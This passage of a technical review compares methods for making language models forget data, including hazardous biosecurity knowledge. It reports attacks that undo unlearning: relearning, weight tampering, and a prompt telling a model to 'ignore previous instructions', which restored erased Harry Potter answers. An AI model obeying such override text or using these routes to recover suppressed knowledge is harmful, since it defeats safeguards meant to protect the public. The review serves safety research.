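Dong and colleagues tested this on GPT-Neo, a family of small open models, with 15,000 passages that an attacker can extract from them. The extraction score below measures how many three-token sequences from the true text reappear in the model's continuation. MAUVE measures how closely generated text resembles human text, and higher is better. These are the results for the 125-million-parameter model:

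| Model | Extraction | MAUVE | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.202 | 0.718 | 17.2 |
| UNDIAL, $\gamma = 3$ | 0.111 | 0.674 | 32.6 |
| UNDIAL, $\gamma = 10$ | 0.019 | 0.450 | 65.6 |
| UNDIAL, $\gamma = 30$ | 0.013 | 0.437 | 64.6 |
| NPO, one epoch | 0.114 | 0.685 | 26.5 |
| NPO, two epochs | 0.038 | 0.026 | 17.7 |
| Gradient ascent, three epochs | 0.092 | 0.119 | 10.5 |

After one epoch, NPO was as good as UNDIAL with $\gamma = 3$, but a second epoch of NPO ruined the model's text. UNDIAL barely changed between $\gamma = 10$ and $\gamma = 30$, as the formula predicts, because the true token's probability in the reference is already almost zero at $\gamma = 10$. This is good evidence that a fixed reference gives training an endpoint. UNDIAL still did some damage, nearly quadrupling perplexity.

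The student also remains far from matching the reference. The 1.3-billion-parameter model ranked the true token first at 95% of positions before unlearning and at 78% after full fine-tuning with $\gamma = 10$. A model that matched the reference would almost never rank it first. The shortfall is probably fortunate, since most of these tokens are ordinary words.

Vasilev, Herold and colleagues (2025), in *Unilogit*, replace the fixed subtraction with a fixed final probability, $1/V$, where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. Let $S = \sum_{i \neq k} e^{z_i}$ be the sum over all the other tokens. The new logit $\tilde z_k$ has to satisfy

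$$\frac{e^{\tilde z_k}}{e^{\tilde z_k} + S} = \frac{1}{V}$$

Multiplying out gives $(V-1)\,e^{\tilde z_k} = S$, so

$$\tilde z_k = \log \frac{S}{V-1}$$

This amounts to an UNDIAL subtraction that adapts to each token, with

$$\gamma = \log\frac{(V-1)\,p_k}{1-p_k}$$

For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, $\gamma$ is 13.1 when the token's probability is 0.80 and 15.7 when it is 0.98. The developer has one fewer setting to tune, and the reference can no longer give high probability to a secret that the model predicts confidently.

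Vasilev and colleagues chose $1/V$ because it represents complete uncertainty about the token, which is reasonable for a random password. But the method applies $1/V$ to every word in the forget set, and it is far too low for words that a retrained model could guess.

They use reverse KL for the same reason RKLD does. In an ablation on the news portion of MUSE, a forward-KL version tuned to preserve the same amount of retain-set knowledge forgot less. This agrees with the results for RKLD, whose reference also makes the secret less likely in most positions.

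Their main MUSE results, all with a KL retain loss, include these:

| Model | Verbatim recall | Factual recall | Retain-set knowledge | Privacy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.6 | 63.3 | 55.0 | −99.8 |
| Retrained | 20.3 | 33.9 | 52.3 | 0 |
| NPO | 40.7 | 59.4 | 50.6 | −93.8 |
| UNDIAL, $\gamma = 8$, low learning rate | 40.8 | 56.0 | 48.6 | −99.8 |
| UNDIAL, $\gamma = 4$, high learning rate | 21.2 | 18.7 | 26.5 | −96.9 |
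| Unilogit, milder run | 39.5 | 54.3 | 52.0 | −99.8 |
| Unilogit, stronger run | 33.6 | 52.5 | 48.2 | −99.7 |

Unilogit has the best trade-off of the methods shown, but its lead is small compared with how far it remains from the retrained model. The privacy score compares a membership attack on each model with the same attack on the retrained one, and zero is ideal. Unilogit hardly changed this score, so an outsider could still tell that the articles had been in the training data.

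The differences were larger on RWKU, where Vasilev and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B without a retain set. Unilogit cut the average score on the forget probes from 68.4 to 20.4, while the score on neighbouring knowledge fell from 77.5 to 65.7. NPO cut the forget score about as much, to 19.3, but lowered the neighbouring score further, to 60.0. UNDIAL's forget score never fell below 56.9, even at fifty times its lowest learning rate. UNDIAL may subtract too little from the logit to remove well-memorised facts, which would explain this result.

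### Which words to edit

UNDIAL and Unilogit, like ULD, lower the logits of ordinary words such as "in" along with those of secrets such as "Karachi". Vasilev and colleagues acknowledge that treating all tokens equally is a limitation.

An experiment in the Unilogit paper suggests that moving closer to the reference can damage the model. The experiment tried to make Llama 3.1 8B forget individual sellers' listings on an e-commerce site. For a seller with 387 items, the best Unilogit run reduced ROUGE on the forgotten listings from 89.3 to 0.2, while ROUGE on other sellers' items fell only from 80.8 to 78.2. This beat UNDIAL (15.1 and 75.9) and NPO (13.4 and 75.0). But in another Unilogit run, the score on other sellers' items fell to 25.8. That run was closer to its reference, with a loss of 10.78 on the forgotten text, compared with 6.64 in the best run. The loss would be $\log V$, or 11.76,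 if every true token had a probability of exactly $1/V$, where $V$ is the vocabulary size.

Dong and colleagues tried a version of UNDIAL that computes the loss only on nouns and named entities, which they find with an ordinary text parser. This version gave a better trade-off between extraction and MAUVE than editing every token.

*SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) selects positions without a parser. It runs the original model over each forget document and ranks the positions by the probability of the true token. Grammar and stock phrases rank high because they are easy to predict, while names, dates and unusual claims rank low. Hu and colleagues argue that this order holds even when the model has memorised the document and every probability is high. They support the claim with six example passages but don't measure how often the ranking misses a secret.

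SHRED then builds its reference in these steps:

1. Skip the opening tokens of each passage, which are hard to predict only because there is little context before them.
2. Take the half of the remaining positions where the true token is least likely, and set that token's probability to zero.
3. At all other positions, use the original model's prediction unchanged.
4. Train the student toward the result with forward KL at every position.

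The unedited positions are the reason SHRED claims to need no retain set. They make up half of the training signal and hold the student to the original model's grammar and phrasing, much as a retain loss would.

The loss as printed can't work, though. Hu and colleagues rescale both the teacher's and the student's probabilities over the reference's top tokens, so the loss never penalises the suppressed token. The loss is zero from the start because the student begins as a copy of the teacher. The experiments show a lot of forgetting, so the code must differ from the formula, perhaps by normalising the student over the whole vocabulary.

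Hu and colleagues compared SHRED with gradient ascent, NPO, RMU (which scrambles the model's internal activations on forget-set text) and several other methods. Most of these used a retain set. In the table, "knowledge to keep" is knowledge of the retain set for MUSE, MMLU accuracy for Hubble (a suite of models trained from scratch to study memorisation) and a mix of general benchmarks for RWKU:

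| Benchmark | Forget-set recall: original / retrained / SHRED | Knowledge to keep: original / retrained / SHRED |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE, news | 0.584 / 0.208 / 0.202 | 0.552 / 0.550 / 0.389 |
| MUSE, Harry Potter | 0.594 / 0.289 / 0.237 | 0.669 / 0.745 / 0.519 |
| Hubble, facts about entities | 1.000 / 0.119 / 0.113 | 0.501 / 0.515 / 0.512 |
| RWKU | 80.1 / none / 27.7 | 63.5 / none / 56.5 |

SHRED comes close to the retrained model on forgetting, and on the news articles it also brought the privacy score to −12.2. General ability held up well on Hubble, but on MUSE, knowledge close to the forget set did not. On TOFU, the probability of correct answers about the authors to be kept fell from 0.99 to 0.74, although overall utility rose because the model got better at questions about real people and places. The unedited words in a forget document can protect grammar, but they carry no information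 about other authors or news stories. SHRED therefore doesn't need a retain set to keep a model fluent, but one would probably still help preserve related facts. On RWKU, a cross-entropy baseline that used a retain set beat SHRED on both measures (26.5 and 58.2).

Hu and colleagues varied the share of positions they edited. Editing 50% to 75% gave the best trade-off on TOFU, and editing all of them was worse. They treat the 100% setting as a substitute for UNDIAL, which they didn't run, but the match is only rough because UNDIAL lowers the logit by a fixed amount.

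SHRED also resisted relearning better than NPO and RMU. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned each unlearned model on 40 of TOFU's 400 forgotten question-answer pairs. The average probability of the forgotten answers rose by 0.15 for SHRED, 0.47 for NPO and 0.67 for RMU. It rose by 0.05 for the retrained model, which had nothing to recover, so SHRED had removed most of the knowledge but not all.

The method can't be expected to remove knowledge that the forget set barely covers. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, it lowered accuracy by only about 3 to 5 points. Hu and colleagues searched the forget documents for keywords from the correct answers and found them for 46% of the questions. Of the five matches they read, only one was a real overlap in content.

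### Filtering unlikely tokens

Setting one probability to zero raises all the others, including those of thousands of tokens that make no sense in the context. An occasional odd word may do little harm in prose, but one wrong token can stop a program from running. The PROD method in *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) therefore filters out unlikely tokens. It removes the true token, rescales the rest, and keeps only the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.8. It then rescales their probabilities to sum to 1.

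Suppose that after the true token is removed, the remaining tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.35 and 0.10, with 0.05 spread over the rest of the vocabulary. The filter keeps only the top two, whose renormalized probabilities are 0.59 and 0.41. Removal has to come before filtering, because if the true token had a probability of 0.80 or more, the filter would keep only that token, and removing it would then leave nothing.

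Jiang and colleagues tested PROD on CodeLlama-7B with three kinds of unwanted code: 100 files standing in for copyrighted code, 1,916 examples of insecure code, and outdated functions from 252 software packages. The baselines were gradient ascent, NPO, FLAT and DPO, which trains the model to prefer a refusal over the answer it should forget. On the copyrighted files, these baselines scored about 90% on forgetting but cut the model's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, by more than 60%.

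To compare the trade-offs, Jiang and colleagues count the share of competing results that a method matches or beats on both forgetting and HumanEval:

| Task | PROD | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted code | 0.418 | 0.153 (gradient ascent) |
| Insecure code | 0.704 | 0.245 (NPO) |
| Outdated functions | 0.580 | 0.516 (NPO) |

The advantage is clear on the first two tasks and slight on the last, which has the shortest passages to forget. In the ablations, the threshold of 0.8 worked best and using no filter worked worst. Jiang and colleagues also tried a negative target for the true token, which adds gradient ascent to the loss, and the model collapsed.

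They also report that cross-entropy did better than KL divergence. Cross-entropy and forward KL are equivalent here, so they must have either used reverse KL, which is a poor fit for a reference with zero probabilities, or changed something else.

### Frozen or moving references

UNDIAL, PROD and SHRED compute the reference from the original model and keep it fixed. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) does the same, and its teacher is the original model with its attention spread more evenly over the text. Unilogit instead makes a new reference at every step by editing the current model's prediction. Vasilev and colleagues reason that if unlearning is working, the current model is closer to the retrained model than the original was, so it is a better starting point for the reference.

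Jiang and colleagues found the opposite. When they let the reference follow the changing model, its output tended to collapse to the most frequent token. They give no figures for this. Their pseudocode also appears to recompute the reference at every step, which contradicts their text.

The algebra suggests that collapse is a real risk. Suppose the reference is the current model's prediction with the true token's probability set to $1/V$. Every other token then has the same ratio $p_j/q_j$, and reverse KL reduces to

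$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = p_k \log (V p_k) + (1-p_k)\log\frac{1-p_k}{1-1/V}$$

This depends only on the true token's own probability. Its gradient on the logits is

$$w\,(1-p_k) \ \text{ for the true token}, \qquad -w\,p_j \ \text{ for the others}, \qquad w = p_k \log\frac{(V-1)\,p_k}{1-p_k}$$

This is the gradient-ascent update apart from the weight $w$. Forward KL to a moving reference gives the same direction with a different weight. So Unilogit, unlike plain gradient ascent, has an endpoint for the secret, but no target for how the other tokens should share the freed probability.

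A frozen reference and a moving one give the same direction at the first step, when the current model is still the original. After that, the frozen reference pushes the runner-up back down whenever that token exceeds its original share. In the four-token example, if training with free logits and small steps lowers the secret to 0.04, a frozen reference ends at (0.04, 0.48, 0.24, 0.24) and a moving one at (0.04, 0.77, 0.095, 0.095). If the target for the secret is close to zero, the moving reference ends with more than 99% of the probability on the runner-up.

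PROD's filter would make this worse. At (0.04, 0.77, 0.095, 0.095), the runner-up has just over 80% of the probability outside the secret. Applied to this prediction, the filter would discard the last two tokens and leave a one-hot reference. A real network shares weights across positions, so a token that is often the runner-up, such as a line break in code, could then dominate predictions at every position.

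Several features of Unilogit could explain why it usually avoids this. It has no filter. Its weight $w$ falls from 10.5 when the secret's probability is 0.80 to 0.07 when it is 0.01 (with 128,000 tokens), so training slows long before the endpoint. On MUSE and the e-commerce data, it also had a retain loss tied to the frozen original model. On RWKU it had no retain loss, but its training lasted three epochs at learning rates of 2e-7 and 5e-7, whereas PROD ran for ten epochs at rates chosen from 1e-6 to 1e-4. Even so, the higher rate cut Unilogit's neighbouring-knowledge score on RWKU to 43.2. The fluency score, which drops when text becomes repetitive, fell from 7.0 to 5.8, as one would expect at the start of a collapse.

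Vasilev and colleagues have evidence that the moving reference helps. In their ablation on MUSE, a model trained toward it forgot more than one trained toward a frozen reference, with the same retain-set knowledge. They also measured the KL divergence between each reference and the retrained model's predictions on 100 forget-set samples. Unilogit's references moved closer to the retrained model during training, while UNDIAL's were no closer than the original model's unedited predictions. But the retain loss also shaped the model that produced Unilogit's references, so this result can't be attributed to the moving reference alone. They conclude that a reference based only on the original model can't get closer to the retrained one. That goes too far, because UNDIAL edits every word by the same amount, and a frozen reference that left ordinary words unchanged might get much closer.

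A moving reference therefore seems workable in short runs with a retain loss, but the frozen reference is safer for longer runs or runs with a filter.

### When the runner-up is a synonym

Keeping the ratios among the other tokens makes sense only if those tokens are harmless. Suppose the second token in the example is another form of the secret. The two forms together have a probability of 0.90 in the original model. UNDIAL with $\gamma = 3$ reduces this to 0.58, and the three other methods reduce it to 0.50. But the second token becomes more likely, rising from 0.10 to 0.42 with UNDIAL and to 0.50 with the other methods. A model that always picks the most likely token would now give the secret in its other form.

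A stronger subtraction can't solve this, because if synonyms make up a share $s$ of the probability outside the true token, the reference leaks the secret with probability at least $s$ for any $\gamma$. The share may well be large, since Li and colleagues found that a model's most likely answers are also the closest in meaning to the one it should forget. Dong and colleagues describe the move to the second most likely token as the purpose of the subtraction.

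None of the papers on the four single-logit methods tracks the probability of paraphrases during training, as Li and colleagues did for gradient ascent and NPO, so the evidence is indirect:

- On MUSE, Unilogit's stronger run closed 63% of the gap to the retrained model in verbatim recall but only 37% in factual recall. The wording went faster than the facts. This fits the synonym problem, but the model trained on articles and the factual test uses questions, which could also explain the difference.
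- On RWKU, Unilogit's milder run scored 15.4 on plain questions and 25.4 on adversarial ones, which try to get at the same facts in other ways. The original model scored about 70 on both.
- Hu and colleagues show an answer from SHRED about a fictitious author born on June 9, 1951. The unlearned model says March 25, 1951. They count this as forgotten, but the year is still right. The retrained model guessed 1971.

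SHRED has a second version for when paraphrases matter. It also removes the most likely tokens under the original model, up to a total probability of 0.9. In the four-token example, this removes both forms of the secret and leaves (0, 0, 0.50, 0.50). But a secret with a probability of 0.98 fills the 0.9 by itself, so its synonyms stay in the reference and the best-memorised secrets lose the added protection. Removing the true token before choosing the others would fix this. PROD removes it first, but then keeps the most likely remaining tokens and discards the rest, which is the worst choice if those tokens are synonyms.

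Lowering one logit can leave a model able to produce the same content in another form, and how much this matters depends on the purpose of unlearning. Copyright protects the expression of an idea, so a model that writes a different program for the same job has arguably forgotten what it should. Insecure code is just as dangerous when the same flaw is written differently. Half of PROD's forgetting score on that task comes from a program that checks for the flaw itself, and PROD's lead there suggests it does more than reword the code. For a home address or a diagnosis, any recognisable form is a leak, so lowering one logit isn't enough unless something else identifies the other forms.

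## ELM: expert and novice prompts

Lowering one logit affects only the words that appear in the forget set, but a developer who wants to remove a model's knowledge of bioweapons can't list every fact to remove. This limited SHRED on WMDP's cybersecurity questions.

*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) presents Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), a method for removing a whole field of knowledge from a model. ELM runs the original model on texts from the field twice, first with a prefix that presents the writer as an expert and then with one that presents the writer as a novice. The reference distribution lowers the probability of words that are more likely after the expert prefix, whether or not they came next in the text. Two synonyms for a technical term can therefore both become less likely, which single-logit methods don't achieve.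 Gandikota and colleagues first posted the paper in October 2024 and revised it in July 2025, and it appeared at NeurIPS that year.

The idea comes from image generators. In 2023 Rohit Gandikota and colleagues trained a diffusion model, which makes pictures by gradually removing noise, to imitate a copy of itself steered away from a chosen attribute. The steering method, called classifier-free guidance, compares the model's predictions with and without a text prompt, then exaggerates the difference, or reverses it to avoid what the prompt describes. After training, the model avoids the attribute without steering.

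### From Bayes' rule to a reference

Let $c_+$ be a novice prefix such as "As a novice in bioweapons:" and $c_-$ the matching expert prefix. For a text $X$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(c\,|\,X) = \frac{P(X\,|\,c)\,P(c)}{P(X)}$$

Dividing the novice version by the expert version cancels $P(X)$:

$$\frac{P(c_+\,|\,X)}{P(c_-\,|\,X)} = \frac{P(X\,|\,c_+)}{P(X\,|\,c_-)}\cdot\frac{P(c_+)}{P(c_-)}$$

The last factor is the same for every text, so a language model can classify texts without being prompted to do so. If it gives a text a much higher probability after the expert prefix than after the novice prefix, the text probably belongs to the expert class.

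ELM multiplies the original probability by this ratio, raised to a power $\eta$ that sets the strength of the edit. For the next token $x_t$ after the text $x_{<t}$, the reference is

$$q(x_t) = \frac{1}{Z}\; p(x_t\,|\,x_{<t})\left(\frac{p(x_t\,|\,c_+,x_{<t})}{p(x_t\,|\,c_-,x_{<t})}\right)^{\eta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. (Normalising at each token isn't quite the same as normalising over whole texts, because it ignores how expert the possible continuations would be. But nobody can sum over all possible texts.)

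ELM subtracts the expert logits from the novice logits and adds $\eta$ times the difference to the original model's logits. This has the same form as the two-model references, but uses one model with two prompts instead of two models.

### A three-token example

Suppose a text reads "The infection was caused by a", and the only possible next words are "paramyxovirus", "virus" and "bug", each a single token.

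| Word | Original | Expert | Novice | Novice ÷ expert | Reference, $\eta = 1$ | Reference, $\eta = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| paramyxovirus | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| virus | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 3.13 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| bug | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 5.00 | 0.07 | 0.36 |

For $\eta = 1$, the unnormalised values are 0.60 × 0.27 = 0.16, 0.38 × 3.13 = 1.19 and 0.02 × 5 = 0.10. Dividing each by their sum, 1.45, gives the reference distribution. The plain term is now more likely than the technical one, as intended.

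At $\eta = 5$ the technical term has almost disappeared and "bug" has risen to 36%, though its probability is only 5% even after the novice prefix. It rises because its probability grows by the largest factor when the prefix changes from expert to novice. Above $\eta \approx 6.3$ it is the most likely word.

Gandikota and colleagues used $\eta = 500$, which gives "bug" practically all the probability in the example. If one word's ratio is only 1% higher than another's, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by about 145, so the original probabilities hardly matter. If the code follows the published formula, the reference is close to one-hot at most positions, and it favors the word most typical of a novice, however unlikely that word is. ELM then loses much of the advantage of a soft reference and resembles *Who's Harry Potter?*, which trained on only the highest-scoring token.

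In the ELM experiments, lower values of $\eta$ weakened the erasure. This may be because the text before each token already shows that an expert is writing. A prefix claiming that the author is a novice may barely change the model's prediction halfway through a virology abstract. The ratios would then stay close to 1 and have little effect unless raised to a very large power.

### Three losses and a small update

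The student is a copy of the original model, and it learns to make the reference's predictions without either prefix. Its loss has up to three parts:

$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{erase}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{retain}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{fluency}}$$

The erase loss trains the student toward the reference on the forget texts, and the retain loss trains it to stay close to the original model's predictions on safe texts. Both losses are forward KL up to a constant.

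Gandikota and colleagues added the fluency loss because small models trained without it produced gibberish when asked about the erased field. It works as follows:

1. Take a prompt from the forget set and append a sentence that calls the topic harmful and suggests moving to something more fun.
2. Generate a continuation from the ELM formula. The new tokens don't count as part of the harmful text, so the continuation can stay fluent.
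3. Train the student on the continuation, with the loss on the new tokens only.

This loss trains the student to continue the kind of answer it produces, whereas the erase loss covers only text from the forget set. It also trains the student to change the subject, a behaviour that doesn't follow from the comparison of expert and novice.

ELM leaves the original weights unchanged and trains low-rank adapters on a few early layers. An adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. At rank 4, an adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 33,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Earlier research located much of a model's factual knowledge in its early and middle layers, and Gandikota and colleagues found that layers 4 to 7 worked best in Zephyr-7B, a small chat model. Changing the rank made no clear difference, but training those layers without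 adapters reduced MMLU accuracy to 45.2%, compared with 56.6% with adapters. It also reduced accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions further, to 25.4%.

### Results on hazardous knowledge

For the main experiment, Gandikota and colleagues used 5,000 texts from WMDP's biosecurity forget set and 1,000 from its cybersecurity forget set, each at most 700 characters long. They tested the models on MMLU and on WMDP's multiple-choice questions, where random guessing scores about 25%. To measure fluency, they had each model write free-form answers to WMDP questions and computed the perplexity of those answers (lower is better) under a separate model, Llama 3.1 8B.

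| Model | Version | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU | Perplexity of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | original | 64.4 | 44.3 | 58.5 | 6.0 |
| | RMU | 30.5 | 27.3 | 57.5 | 24.8 |
| | ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 10.9 |
| Llama3-8B | original | 71.2 | 45.3 | 62.1 | 9.1 |
| | RMU | 49.4 | 37.0 | 40.1 | 4.1 |
| | ELM | 33.3 | 26.6 | 57.2 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | original | 82.7 | 61.8 | 80.8 | 3.2 |
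| | ELM | 33.1 | 27.1 | 78.4 | 4.8 |
| | ELM, no fluency loss | 32.7 | 27.5 | 78.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama3-70B | original | 82.4 | 54.8 | 77.7 | 2.8 |
| | ELM | 33.7 | 28.2 | 75.2 | 4.8 |
| | ELM, no fluency loss | 32.1 | 28.0 | 75.7 | 4.3 |

On Zephyr-7B, ELM and RMU remove the targeted knowledge about equally well, and RMU keeps slightly more general knowledge. ELM's answers are more fluent, with less than half the perplexity of RMU's. ELM also works on much larger models, where it lowers biosecurity accuracy from above 82% to about 33%, while MMLU drops by two to three points.

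Perplexity is a weak measure of fluency because repetitive text is easy to predict and scores well. On Llama3-8B, both unlearned models score better than the original, but this doesn't show that they write better. The comparison with RMU on that model is also doubtful, because Gandikota and colleagues tried only 18 settings for RMU, and RMU did much better in a later, wider search on a similar model.

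### What each loss contributes

They then removed or replaced each loss in turn on Zephyr-7B:

| Version | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU | Perplexity of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 11.0 |
| No erase loss | 64.8 | 42.7 | 58.0 | 2.7 |
| No retain loss | 24.3 | 25.8 | 23.6 | 22.0 |
| No fluency loss | 27.6 | 26.4 | 55.7 | 29.8 |
| Random reference in the erase loss | 57.9 | 28.7 | 57.8 | 10.9 |
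| Random Wikipedia text in the fluency loss | 29.8 | 30.0 | 56.6 | 13.1 |

It is mainly the retain loss that confines the damage to the dangerous field. Without it, MMLU accuracy falls to the level of guessing, so comparing expert and novice prompts isn't enough on its own.

The most informative test replaces the reference with random values. Biosecurity accuracy then stays at 57.9%, so ELM's result there depends on the expert and novice predictions. In cybersecurity, the random reference lowers accuracy almost as much as the real one. Disrupting the model on cybersecurity text seems to be enough to bring accuracy close to guessing, so ELM's cybersecurity results are weak evidence that its reference matters.

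Removing the fluency loss nearly triples Zephyr-7B's perplexity but changes almost nothing for Qwen2.5-32B and Llama3-70B. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that larger models have more precise internal classifiers. If a large model's expert and novice predictions differ only where knowledge matters, their ratio is close to 1 for grammar and ordinary words, and the reference remains readable. A small model's two predictions probably also differ in random ways, and raising their ratio to the power of 500 makes small random differences large. This explanation is plausible but untested. The adapters may also disturb a large model less.

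### Harry Potter

Gandikota and colleagues also used ELM to remove knowledge of Harry Potter from Llama 2 7B Chat, using 3,000 passages from the novels. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the books fell from 66.4% to 38.3%, compared with 51.0% for RMU and 58.6% for the model that Eldan and Russinovich released with *Who's Harry Potter?*. The ELM model also had the highest MMLU score of the three, 45.3% compared with 47.0% for the original model, and its text was as fluent as the original's. The researchers caution that a more thorough search might have found better settings for RMU.

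ELM therefore improves clearly on the earlier method, but 38.3% is still well above guessing. Part of the reason may be that many people who have never read the books know who the main characters are. ELM leaves a fact alone if an expert and a novice are equally likely to state it.

### Later evaluations

Other researchers have since used ELM as a baseline. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) compares it with RMU and a new method, also called CRISP, which finds internal features that are active mainly on the forget texts and trains the model to suppress them. The paper tried 200 settings for each method on WMDP. On Llama 3.1 8B, ELM reduced biosecurity accuracy from 68.3% to 41.4%, while RMU reduced it to 34.5% and CRISP to 30.9%. ELM also lowered accuracy on ordinary biology questions from 76.8% to 62.2%, and the fluency of its text about biology fell from 1.24 to 0.25 on a scale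 of 0 to 2. ELM did much better in cybersecurity, where it reduced accuracy to 30.8% and beat RMU on the combined score.

In one ELM example, the prompt is a harmless opening about how viruses need host cells to replicate. The ELM model's continuation is "blah blah blah", followed by a statement that it will talk about something else. This resembles the behaviour that the fluency loss trains.

A separate question is whether ELM removes knowledge or only blocks access to it, which also arises for the earlier methods it builds on. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish image generators in which erasure interferes with the guidance toward a concept from those in which erasure makes the concept itself less likely.

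The first evidence suggested that ELM removed the knowledge. Gandikota and colleagues trained simple classifiers on Zephyr-7B's activations and found almost no trace of the answers at any layer. Automated searches for prompts that would bring the knowledge back also failed. Retraining on the forget set raised biosecurity accuracy from 29.7% to 42.2%, recovering just over a third of the loss.

Later tests were less favourable. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, including Gandikota, 2025) compared eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B Instruct. Before any attack, ELM had the second-best balance of forgetting and general ability, just behind the best. Attacks that changed only the prompt recovered some of the knowledge, and the strongest attack that modified the model itself restored biosecurity accuracy to its original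 level. Most of the other methods also lost much of their effect.

Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, had a similar result with eleven concepts, such as Harry Potter, golf and uranium. They measured accuracy as a percentage of the original model's:

| Model | After ELM | After relearning | Related topics after ELM |
|---|---|---|---|
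| Gemma 2 2B | 15.0 | 85.4 | 53.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2 | 103.1 | 71.1 |

The relearning texts didn't contain the answers to the test questions, so the models can't simply have relearned them, and most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Gandikota and colleagues' classifiers probably missed it because simple classifiers can detect knowledge only in a form they can read. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' own method, which edits the weights directly, held up better, at 51.5% and 65.4% after relearning.

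One possible cause is that unlearning methods leave too much knowledge in the token embeddings, the vectors through which words enter the model, as Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) argue in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*. After relearning, Llama 3.1 8B regained most of the knowledge that RMU and CRISP had erased, scoring 70% and 76%, compared with 84% for the original model. Editing the embeddings as well lowered these scores to 47% and 52%. Suslik and colleagues didn't test ELM, but its adapters also leave the embeddings unchanged, so it may have the same weakness.

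ELM may still be a useful barrier for a company that keeps its model's weights private, but these results give little reason to rely on it alone when the weights are public.

### The model's idea of a novice

Nobody has a version of Llama that never learned virology, so ELM's target on WMDP is the original model's prediction of how a novice would write. That prediction depends on training data, and people who know nothing about virology rarely write about the details of viral genetics. The model has to extrapolate from how novices write about other subjects, and may reproduce their tone more than their lack of knowledge.

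In one published output, an ELM model asked about the role of a viral protein in cancer jokes about computer viruses, turns to video games and mentions "the novice writer". In another, a model asked about a laboratory technique lists inspirational quotes with uncertain attributions. A real novice would be more likely to admit to not knowing or make a poor guess. The fluency loss, as well as the novice prefix, probably encourages these changes of subject. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that the text sometimes lacks coherence and that the change to the probabilities may be too aggressive.

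Because the ratio raises the probability of words that novices use, the reference may also make a plain-language version of a dangerous fact more likely while it suppresses the technical version. Multiple-choice questions in technical language wouldn't necessarily detect this.

The opposite error is to make the novice too ignorant. The model has probably learned that people who know nothing about bioweapons tend to know little about immunology either, so ELM's reference also lowers the probability of harmless biology text. This is consistent with the drop in performance on ordinary biology and related topics in the later evaluations. Naming the dangerous subject narrowly in both prefixes might help, but only if the model can predict what someone who understands immunology but knows nothing about weapons would write. A developer can check this before training by generating text from the reference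 and reading it.

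## DUET: a prompted copy of the model as teacher

ELM builds its reference from the contrast between two prompts. A simpler approach is to use a single prompt that tells the original model to act as if it lacked some knowledge. A chat model told to act as if it had never heard of Harry Potter will decline most questions about the books and answer other questions much as before. Researchers call this in-context unlearning. It requires no training, but it works only while the instruction is in the prompt.

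*DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) measured both effects on Llama 3.2 3B. On 500 questions about the books, the instruction lowered the model's ROUGE-L score from 40.0 to 4.5. When the prompt also told the model to ignore previous instructions, the score rose back to 37.6. DUET uses distillation to make the behaviour permanent. As in LEAF-OPD, only the teacher reads the instruction, and the student learns to copy the teacher's predictions. After training, the student doesn't need an instruction that a user could override.

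### How DUET trains the student

Each training step works as follows:

1. Run the teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, on the instruction followed by a question. Record its logits for the first token of the answer.
2. Run the student on the question alone and record its logits at the same position.
3. Select the $K$ tokens with the highest teacher logits. DUET uses $K = 1000$.
4. Add up a penalty for the gap between the two models' logits on those tokens, and update the student.

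The loss for one question is

$$L = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } K \text{ of teacher}} h\!\left(z_i^{\text{student}} - z_i^{\text{teacher}}\right), \qquad h(d) = \begin{cases} d^2/2 & |d| \le 1 \\ |d| - 1/2 & |d| > 1 \end{cases}$$

The function $h$ is the standard Huber loss. Its gradient is the gap, clipped to $[-1, 1]$, so a few tokens with very large gaps can't dominate the update.

The procedure uses neither the secret answers nor refusals. For the Harry Potter books, a language model wrote 100 questions totalling 1,319 tokens, while the books contain about 1.44 million tokens. Increasing the questions to 500 made almost no difference.

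DUET trains only the first token because that token largely determines what follows. A model that begins with "Unfortunately" will usually go on to refuse. Training on the teacher's full answer at the same learning rate produced about the same amount of forgetting but lowered MMLU from 61.5 to 55.9.

Zhong and colleagues give two reasons for matching only the top logits and leaving them raw. First, most of the vocabulary never affects the output, so matching all of it adds noise. Second, probabilities show only how tokens compare with each other, while logits also have an absolute level. But predictions depend only on the differences between logits, so the absolute level matters only because the loss leaves most tokens out. Rescaling probabilities over the top $K$ would again ignore a secret outside that group, whereas matching raw logits sets the level of the refusal words relative to all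 other tokens. This works because the student starts with the teacher's weights, so both models' logits are on the same scale.

DUET applies the same loss to 100 general-knowledge questions mixed into the training batches. The teacher's prompt includes the instruction for these questions too, but an instruction about Harry Potter should not affect the answer to a geography question. Using a single loss removes the need for a weight $\lambda$ between two separate losses, though the share of general questions in the mix plays a similar role.

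### Results

These are the results for Llama 3.2 3B, with ROUGE-L for the first two columns:

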